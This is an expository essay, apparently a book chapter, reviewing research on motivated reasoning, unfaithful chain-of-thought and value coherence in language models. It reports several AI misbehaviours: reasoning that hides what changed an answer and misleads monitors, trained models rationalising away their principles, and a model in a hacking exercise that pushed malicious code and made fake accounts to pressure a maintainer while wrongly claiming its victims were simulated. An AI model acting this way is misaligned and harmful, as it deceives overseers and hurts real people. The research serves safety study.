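*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* illustrates the difficulty of telling whether a model's moral judgement has improved, using two models from 2024. Researchers asked each model 1,000 times whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did so 99.2% of the time. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never answered yes, and o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. If this were an arithmetic question, we could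 say whether the reasoning model had improved. But a utilitarian will think it had, while someone who believes it is wrong to push the man will think it had reasoned itself out of a sound moral objection.

Developers can still check some things that bear on goals, including factual claims and consistency. They could reward a model whenever its answers to the two questions about the deer fit together, and with enough training its omission bias might disappear. But the model could earn this reward by always having the deer killed or by always keeping it alive. Lee and her co-authors chose their 218 dilemmas by telling a model to follow each of five moral theories and keeping only the dilemmas where at least two theories led to consistent but opposite answers. If developers rewarded consistency on these dilemmas, the model's existing preferences would still determine which answer it gave.

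## Do present models reason to their conclusions or rationalise them?

Lee and her co-authors suspected that once a model has chosen inaction in a moral dilemma, its later reasoning may only defend that choice. Other researchers have tested this more directly, with experiments that nobody can run on people. They can ask a model the same question twice without it remembering the first time, plant a false record of its answer, examine its internal activity before it writes any reasoning, or retrain it to favour the opposite conclusion and see whether its arguments change.

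### Sticking to an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. They then told each model how another model had supposedly answered and how often that adviser was right, and asked for a final answer. They had invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or offer no answer. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

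The most thorough tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. It changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Seeing its answer raised the model's confidence in it by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had learned nothing new about the city. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it.

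To test whether the model was simply copying the answer it saw, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so its response still depended on the question. In another version, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The bias toward the visible answer disappeared: the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. A similar model's answer should be about as good a clue as its own, so it is hard to justify treating the two differently on the evidence.

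Yet the model also gave in too easily to criticism. Suppose it is 80% sure of answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should fall to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted. At that rate it would drop to about 0.37 here, and the model would switch. When the adviser agreed, its confidence rose only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Someone engaged in ordinary motivated reasoning would play down criticism and welcome support. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential to anyone who contradicts them.

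Gemma answered with a single letter, so this experiment shows attachment to an answer but not the invention of reasons for it. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the reasons by measuring how much more readily models credited good features to options they had chosen than to those they had rejected. On this measure, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4o mini scored 0.32 and GPT-4o scored 0.12. After further training on 2,500 examples, many of which made the model assess the same feature in both a chosen and a rejected option, they scored −0.07 and 0.01. Telling models to reason step by step was less reliable, halving GPT-4o mini's score but raising a Qwen model's from 0.07 to 0.28.

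In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, which, unlike questions about latitude, may not have correct answers. Each model rated its preference between two options on a seven-point scale. Wang and Koch then presented each dilemma again and mentioned a position the model had not chosen. When they described it as the model's own previous answer, GPT-4o came to favour it over its real preference 90% of the time, compared with 29% when they said only that some people found the position reasonable. In a smaller test, removing the word "your" from the false reminder cut GPT-4o's rate from 80.6% to 13.3%.

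GPT-4o accepted a false record of its choice, much like the people who explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. Trusting one's past judgement can be reasonable. Someone who remembers concluding that a bridge was unsafe, but has forgotten why, should probably stay off it. But GPT-4o still had the whole dilemma available and could have reconsidered it.

Newer models were harder to fool. The false reminder changed GPT-5.4's position in 12% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 19%, although it still changed Qwen 3.7 Max's in 42%. When a model had adopted the planted position, Wang and Koch gave it an argument for its original view. GPT-4o kept the planted position in 26% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47%. They compare this to the way people defend a commitment. However, their second prompt repeated the false reminder alongside the argument, so the models may have been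 responding to the reminder again.

### Believing one's own essay

In Bem and McConnell's experiment, students who thought they had freely chosen to write against their own opinion came to agree with what they had written. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried a similar experiment on GPT-4o. In 900 separate conversations, they had it write an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or on a neutral topic. They assigned some of the essays. For others, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which side to take, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin's leadership from its broad knowledge.

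Compared with a neutral essay, a favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations when the researchers had ordered GPT-4o to write it, and by 1.24 when the model had apparently chosen to. A critical essay lowered the rating by 0.81 standard deviations when it was ordered and by 1.09 when it was apparently chosen. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, judge the quality of the essays, and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice.

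People who are ordered to write an essay usually change their minds very little, because they can attribute what they wrote to the order. GPT-4o's views shifted about three-quarters as much when it was ordered to write as when it was given a choice, so most of the effect doesn't look like human dissonance. After a page of praise for Putin, more praise is a likely continuation of the text. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift, but argue that it can't explain why the shift was larger when GPT-4o had a choice. They describe the result as a functional analogue of human selfhood.

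Cummins and colleagues disagreed in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that a favourable or critical essay affected GPT-4o's ratings whether or not GPT-4o was presented as its author. They also pointed out that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model, so the different results from ordering GPT-4o to write an essay and giving it a choice can be explained without assuming that it has a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and offered new data against the finding about authorship.

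Even if the effect of choice is real, its mechanism is unclear. In the text that models learn from, people who volunteer to praise a leader probably go on to praise him more than people who do it because their boss told them to. A model that had learned this pattern would shift further after a choice, even if it had no discomfort to relieve or self-image to protect. Not every model shows this effect in a suitable situation, either. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulations of three classic experiments, in which some artificial participants followed decision procedures based on psychological theories such as Festinger's and Bem's. A minimal participant without these procedures showed no attitude change in any condition.

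Whatever causes the shift, it could affect an AI's decisions. If the charity's system wrote a moving appeal for Leila and then decided in the same session how to spend the $5,000, the appeal might influence the decision even though the system had learned nothing new about her.

### Working backwards from a hint

A model's written reasoning may leave out what changed its answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced them (cited in Mirtaheri and Belkin, *Catching rationalization in the act*, 2026). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced a model's internal steps and found it working back from an answer the user had suggested. For example, if a calculation ends with multiplying by 5 and the user expects 4, a model can divide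 4 by 5 and present 0.8 as the result of the previous step.

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for signs of rationalising across thousands of multiple-choice questions. They asked three small models, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, each question with and without a hint. This let them apply the counterfactual test of rationalising, which is hard to apply to people, to every answer. Suppose a model answers C on its own and then sees a hint that favours A. If it sticks with C, they call it resistant, and if it switches to A, they call its reasoning motivated. They call a model aligned if it had already chosen A without the hint.

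Some hints attributed an answer to an expert, and others marked one answer as correct in a tag. The most effective kind presented the answer as the model's own earlier reply, which the user then asked it to explain. The models switched to the hinted answer least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions, presumably because a model relies less on a hint when it can work out the answer itself.

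The researchers then set aside all responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint and used the rest to train probes, which are small programs that learn to make predictions from a model's internal activity. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would switch, with scores between 65% and 82%. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random case of switching above a random case of another kind, so guessing would score 50%. At separating only motivated answers from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

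Another probe predicted which answer the hint had favoured. In one test with Qwen 3 8B, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, hardly better than chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. The model seemed to return to the hint shortly before answering, although it never mentioned the hint in its text.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, also found evidence that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Deciding early isn't necessarily rationalising. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance and lists the symptoms afterwards is giving her real reasons if those symptoms are what she recognised. But Mirtaheri and Belkin cite research in which some models seemed to form their answers to multi-step arithmetic problems as they went along.

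The early probes may also be detecting uncertainty rather than commitment to the hinted answer. A model that is unsure of an answer is easier to sway, so a probe that detected only uncertainty could still score well above chance. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the switching.

### Unfaithful reasoning and motivated reasoning

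Mirtaheri and Belkin call any switch to the hinted answer "motivated reasoning", but some of these switches may be sensible. If an expert says the answer is A, a model that is unsure has a good reason to move towards A. The problem is that it writes as though it had worked out A unaided. With the most effective kind of hint, the user asked the model to explain an answer that was already there, which is close to asking for a rationalisation.

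Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish two faults that can occur independently. Reasoning is unfaithful if the text doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer, and motivated if that process is slanted towards a conclusion.

Suppose an assistant assessing a weak business plan writes that the user is hoping for encouragement, dwells on the plan's strengths, and passes quickly over the fact that the money will run out in March. If it really reached its favourable verdict this way, the text is faithful but the reasoning is motivated. Making models report their reasoning accurately would expose this bias but not remove it. A second assistant might see immediately that the plan will run out of money, then write out a calculation that played no part in its verdict. Its text is unfaithful, but its judgement is unbiased. A third assistant that praises the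 plan to win approval, and cites only the size of the market, is both unfaithful and motivated.

Whether a model mentions an influence may also depend on whether the influence conflicts with its own reasoning. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases, but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. A hint that points to the wrong answer leaves the model with a discrepancy to explain, whereas a helpful hint agrees with its working. The model may have left some helpful hints unmentioned because it solved those puzzles without them. But it might also fail to mention an inherited bias that agreed with its other views.

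### When training fixes the conclusion

Howe and Carroll also examined how motivated reasoning can arise. They used reinforcement learning to give copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, a strong tendency, then told them to follow written principles that required the opposite. There were five settings:

| What training rewarded | What the principles then required |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
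| Recommending the safe option | Recommending the risky option |
| Recommending the risky option | Recommending the safe option |
| Recommending a smaller reward now | Recommending a larger reward later |
| Recommending a larger reward later | Recommending a smaller reward now |

For each training question, a copy wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning and an answer. The researchers used the best- and worst-scoring responses as examples of what to do and avoid, and went through the questions ten times. As training continued, the copies followed the principles less and increasingly distorted them to fit what they had learned to do. One justified writing a racist essay as good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism. Another, told to value long-term benefit, recommended a smaller immediate reward over a larger later one, arguing that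 the larger one might not be needed in a year.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its scores rose over training in all five settings. To check the model's ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 examples on the same scale. The researcher and the model gave the same score in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46, although in one case they gave scores at opposite ends of the scale. When the researchers grouped scores of 1 and 2 together, and 3 to 5 together, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Motivated reasoning could also mislead automatic monitors. A small model sometimes approved an answer after reading the reasoning for it but rejected the same answer when shown the answer alone.

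The best evidence that these copies were rationalising comes from the two trained towards opposite preferences. They began as the same model and answered the same kinds of question, but the copy trained to be cautious explained away principles that favoured risk, while the copy trained to take risks explained away those that favoured caution. Their rewards had determined their conclusions, and each found arguments to match. When the copies chose between options, the researchers scored only the final recommendation, apart from a penalty for bad formatting, so training strengthened any reasoning that led to the rewarded choice, good or bad.

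The measurements are less certain than the overall pattern. The judge could see the principles, so it may have marked reasoning as motivated partly because it led to a forbidden answer, and the human rater may have done the same. The judge was checked in only one setting, at one stage of training. In the main experiment, the prompt asked most of the copies to name the option they thought correct before going through the principles, which encouraged them to justify that option. Without that request they followed the principles more often, but in most settings they still followed them less as training went on. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

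Another possible, though less interesting, explanation is that ten training passes through about 235 questions gave a small model a habit that no instruction could override, so its answer was fixed before it began reasoning. That would still count as rationalising, since the reasons did not affect the conclusion. But it would not show that the model had weighed the principles and found an excuse not to follow them, as a person with a guilty conscience might.

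Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train a model only on examples that contradict its principles. They ask whether a mixture with 5% bad examples would have a proportionate effect, or whether the model would learn to ignore them. Ordinary ratings probably create this milder conflict, because raters usually reward honest answers but sometimes reward flattering ones.

### Do stronger models do the same?

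*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested four much more capable models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pate and colleagues had given models little freedom in how to analyse the evidence, but Yang's agents could write code, try different statistical methods and stop when they were satisfied, which gave them more opportunity to find the result they expected.

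In the medical task, an agent received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or X, while the numbers stayed the same. All four agents had already judged alcohol a more likely cause of cancer than the vaccine. The exposure was harmful in these records, and a sound analysis showed that it nearly doubled the odds of cancer. But an agent could make the effect shrink or vanish by adjusting for follow-up visits and medication use. That adjustment was a mistake because both came after the exposure and could have resulted from it.

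Every agent except GPT-5.6 Sol consistently found alcohol harmful but failed to do so for the vaccine. As with the numerate partisans in Kahan's study, good earlier evidence could justify the difference. Yang therefore built a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. If the agents had merely thought that the adjustment suited vaccine studies, they should have preferred it for the vaccine in both sets. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on the mistaken adjustment:

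| Agent | Harmful exposure, called alcohol | Harmful exposure, called vaccine | Harmless exposure, called alcohol | Harmless exposure, called vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and, less often, Gemini preferred the mistaken method more when it gave the result they expected. Claude used it to clear the vaccine, but never to blame alcohol. Claude also kept searching when the sound method gave an unexpected result. After first trying that method on the harmful exposure, it ran an average of 4.5 more commands when the exposure was labelled as a vaccine and 1.1 when it was labelled as alcohol.

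Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, and the caution seems right. An analyst who isn't sure which method is correct should trust a method less if it produces an implausible result, so changing methods when the result changes can be reasonable. In this task, however, the order of events showed which method was correct, whatever the result. Yang made this clearer to GLM-5.2 by telling it to estimate the total effect of the exposure and describing the visits and medication as "post-exposure". It then found the vaccine harmful in 46% of runs, up from 12%, but found alcohol harmful in 100%. Some of the bias therefore remained even when the agent had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

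Results from small models carry over only partly to stronger ones. Wang and Koch found that false reminders had much less influence on most newer models, yet Claude Opus 4.8 used a mistaken method to clear the vaccine in two-thirds of its runs. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes and Howe and Carroll's training experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might resist a bad argument or construct a better one. Howe and Carroll suggest that motivated reasoning may be less common on problems that a model can't solve without writing out its steps, but they haven't tested this. Yang's agents were defending beliefs about the world, not final goals.

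GPT-5.6 Sol shared the other agents' beliefs about alcohol and vaccines, but they didn't determine how it analysed the records. Yang found from its reasoning that it often applied a fixed rule whether or not the results supported its beliefs. The effect did appear in another task, where it was more likely to find election fraud when the same data was labelled Venezuela instead of the United States. Still, the medical task shows that a capable model can hold a strong opinion without choosing its methods to protect that opinion. It could do this because statisticians have a rule for which measurements to adjust for, and an agent can adopt that rule before it sees any results. An AI examining its own final goal would have no such agreed method, and it would know from the start which conclusion would let it keep the goal.

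## Do present models have goals of their own, and do they revise them?

The experiments on rationalising mostly concern answers and beliefs, such as the latitude of a city or the danger of a vaccine. An AI can reason about its goals only if it has some. If the charity's system saved Leila in one session, the five other children in the next and nobody in the third, with no pattern to its choices, it would have no goal to examine. Any argument it wrote for saving Leila could then be neither a correct judgement about its goal nor a rationalisation of it.

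Researchers measure preference coherence, the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. They also check whether the ranking affects what a model does, since a model could list its priorities in the same order every time someone asked and then ignore them. One recent experiment let models rewrite the instructions that guide them.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence that models have values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair appeared in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They repeated the questions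 to estimate how likely a model was to choose one state over the other, such as an 80% chance of choosing the parrot.

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these probabilities. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows the model to waver. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

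where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 when the averages are the same and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better such a function predicted its choices. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices between pairs would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1%.

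The rankings also had some influence on answers to open questions. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire in a Boston museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The rankings also contained preferences that a model might not report. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny valuing people differently by country if asked outright. A model in this position couldn't find the preference by asking itself what it valued, and would have to study its own choices as the researchers did.

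Larger models ranked the outcomes more similarly, even when the models came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the models inherited their values from a common source, though the values are still their own in the sense that they shape what the models choose.

### Making one option slightly better

It is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that the preferences will extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by altering outcome statements from the 2025 study. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the feature that made each outcome better or worse, then wrote three versions with less of that feature and three with more. Together with the original, these formed a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a disease might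 run from a treatment that slightly eases the symptoms to a complete cure. The researchers dropped ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, did not reliably agree with, which left 100.

Each model then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven steps of one ladder over one statement. If p₁ is the rate for the worst step and p₇ the rate for the best, a curve is strictly monotonic, in the paper's sense, when it never falls:

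p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

In an example from Ajayi and colleagues, a model chooses the seven steps 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time, and its curve passes. If the fifth figure were 48%, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the fifth step less often than the fourth, although the fifth has more of what makes the outcome good. A large enough fall makes the model's preferences circular, so that it prefers the fourth step to the parrot, the parrot to the fifth step, and the fifth step to the fourth. A money pump exploits preferences of this kind.

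The table shows the share of curves that never fell, for models tested both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one about 99% of the time, so the models' failures did not come from misunderstanding the ladders. GPT-5.4's judgements went wrong when it had to weigh the steps against something else.

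Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent, and the smallest one with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest the cause may be distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model might learn a tidier version of the larger one's preferences, but they haven't tested this.

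They think reasoning brings out preferences a model already has rather than creating new ones, because it helped least on the subjects where models were least consistent. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 rose from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The two weakest subjects were religion and personal freedom. People disagree deeply about both, so the models may have learned contradictory views from their writing. This is discouraging for an AI that hopes to sort out its inherited values by thinking, because thinking seems to help least where those values conflict most. But comparisons between models suggest the opposite, since reasoning most helped Nano, which had been the least coherent of the three.

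Some of the improvement may also come from how the test works. A curve passes if it never falls, even if it never rises, so a model that chose the parrot over every step of a ladder would score perfectly on that curve. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score of the 16 configurations, but its curves were notably flat. On a separate test, only 58% of them showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. In GPT-5.4, reasoning reduced that share from 77% to 66%. Reasoning may therefore have made the models firmer about the comparison statements without making them more sensitive to the improvements.

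The test is also strict because one different answer in 20 can be enough to fail a curve. On average, the models' curves were close to ones that never fell, and knowing a step's position on its ladder helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. So the models generally favour better outcomes, and the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues drew their sets of three at random from 500 very different outcomes, where a cycle requires a large mistake, while Ajayi and colleagues looked at small differences. Someone can have preferences without having precise ones. A traveller may know which of two similar hotels is better and still agree to pay $200 for the worse one on Monday, then refuse to pay $200 for the better one on Tuesday.

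A much larger survey, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 106 models questions based on surveys of human values, with 150,000 queries per model. Small changes in wording could reverse a model's answer, but its answers varied around a stable average that instructions changed little. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of any national group of people. A single answer may therefore be a poor guide to a model's values while the average of thousands is a good one. But a model with a stable average can still make individual decisions that are inconsistent with each other.

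### Acting against stated values

Choosing between "A" and "B" is also very different from helping someone. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values models stated with the advice they gave. Its 4,941 scenarios describe people seeking guidance on personal, social and ethical dilemmas. For each, a model first said whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then advised the person, either immediately or after writing out four steps of reasoning. Other models judged which values the advice promoted.

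Advice that perfectly matched the stated values would score 1, and random labels would score about 0.3. On a sample of 500 scenarios, reasoning lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.42 for GPT-4o, from 0.48 to 0.43 for a small Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.40 for a small Qwen model. Of the four models, only Gemini 3 Flash improved, from 0.48 to 0.50. Rakshit and colleagues call this pattern pseudo-deliberation, because the models appear to reason from principles that then don't govern what they do. GPT-4o often discussed values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback teaches models to keep to socially acceptable values in the final answer.

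These scores probably overstate the gap. An adviser can favour benevolence and give kind advice without expressing a view on benevolence, and can consider someone's ambition before deciding that it isn't relevant. The judging models also agreed only moderately with human judges (Cohen's kappa about 0.62). Still, reasoning made most of these models less faithful to their stated values, whereas it usually made Ajayi's models more coherent. One difference is that Rakshit and colleagues prompted the models to write a fixed series of steps, while Ajayi and colleagues used recent models' built-in reasoning modes where these existed. The exception, Gemini 3 Flash, is the newest of the four, so the result may not hold for current models.

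A far more serious gap appeared in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models can hack. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

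Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. If this belief had been its reason for attacking, it should have held back when it could tell that its targets were real. But it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less clear results in models from other developers.

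This looks like rationalising, since the model attacked whether or not its excuse was available. A more charitable explanation is that the model may not have properly considered the victims while looking for the flag, and the researchers' question drew its attention to them. Such negligence would explain some of the attacks, but not the repeated bad arguments that the victims didn't exist. Either way, the model's answer to a question about harm did not predict its conduct. If a system's goal is whatever it acts to bring about, as Häggström proposed, then in those runs getting the flag took priority over sparing the victims.

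### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models change themselves in a limited way, by writing their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted or rejected the draft. It could repeat this up to 20 times or declare that it had finished. Stroganov asked the model to make a better version of itself in some runs, asked for a happier version in others, and set no goal in the rest. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54.

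| Model | Runs it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 (67%) | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 (22%) | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4% |

Stopping depended more on the model than on the task, although models stopped most often when they had no assigned goal (15 of 18 runs) and least often when asked to improve (7 of 18). Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit, and it was still revising its prompt at version 101.

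A model that keeps revising may be making real progress, so Stroganov checked a sample of the changes from the improvement runs. Each model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which was which, and its verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. None of GPT-4o's 20 comparisons favoured either prompt. GPT-5.1's new prompts did worse than the old ones in 8 of 18 comparisons and better in only 3. Claude Opus's new prompts did better in 7 of 10 and worse in 1. However, most of the gains by the two Claude models came from their first version, and their few later changes were as likely to hurt as to help.

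The models nonetheless justified their changes with confidence. GPT-4o described version 50 of its long run as a "remarkable evolution" in empathy and ethical innovation, though it had mainly swapped words, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded". Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". None of the models considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. Their justifications don't depend on whether the new version was better, which is characteristic of rationalising. But the instructions had asked for a better version, so the models may have been writing the kind of report the task seemed to call for.

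Gemini 3 Pro's attempts to become happier are the clearest case. It gave itself a series of characters and dropped each one after finding a fault in it. In one run, it abandoned the Weaver for the Gardener because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, then abandoned the Gardener because managing a garden is a burden. A few versions later it was the Weaver again, and it went from Weaver to Gardener three times in 20 versions. It gave a reason for each change, but it kept returning to characters it had rejected, so its reasons can't have come from a steady judgement about which character was happier.

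The models' written values changed much less than their wording. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most of every model's runs, usually from the first version. No model adopted deception, manipulation, seeking power or causing harm as a value, even when it was free to choose any goal. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped its language about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

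These results don't show that the models examined their values and decided to keep them. The models could change only their prompts, and the same trained network wrote every version. If training had given that network a tendency to write about honesty, the tendency would survive any number of revisions. Stroganov ran a check that supports this reading, in which five of the models also described their values without doing any rewriting. Each model's final prompts resembled its own description more than any other model's. Because no model could alter its network, the experiment can't show whether one that could would protect its goals, as the theory of goal preservation predicts. It also measured only the content of the prompts, which can reveal little about conduct, as Mythos 5 shows. The exact stopping rates are uncertain too, because each condition had three runs and each developer gave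 its models instructions that Stroganov couldn't see.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This is some evidence that models may resist retraining of their values, but it doesn't show that they would act to prevent such a change.

### How much a model's agreement is worth

Anthropic wants its models to examine their values and accept them. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the character they intend Claude to have, and hope that it can reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which it endorses these values after careful thought. Their reasons are practical as well as moral. They expect values imposed from outside to be brittle, and say that such values may "crack under pressure" or "be rationalized away", while values that an agent has understood and examined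 should hold steady. They also invite Claude to challenge anything in the document, and want to know if it disagrees after genuine reflection.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, describes how Anthropic showed four models the full constitution and asked each of them 25 times whether they endorsed it. According to a set of notes also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Mythos Preview endorsed it in the opening sentence of every response. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently endorsed it, but only after working through its tensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. One response allowed for criticism but said that the values "feel like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing".

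But the constitution is also training material. Anthropic says that Claude uses it to write training conversations, to produce responses that fit its values, and to rank possible responses, all of which can help train later versions. The document also lists several Claude models among its contributors. A new model that agrees with the constitution is therefore agreeing with a text that helped shape its judgement and that earlier versions helped write.

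Training can quickly change what a model says about its values, without any reflection. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained copies of one small Llama model on two popular collections of sample conversations. One collection raised the probability that the model would take a neutral position on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The other made the model more likely to support immigration. Later training on people's preferences between responses usually had little effect, because the preferred and rejected responses in the standard collections expressed nearly the same values. Either copy could have reported its position sincerely, but they differed because of the examples they were trained on, not because one had found a better argument.

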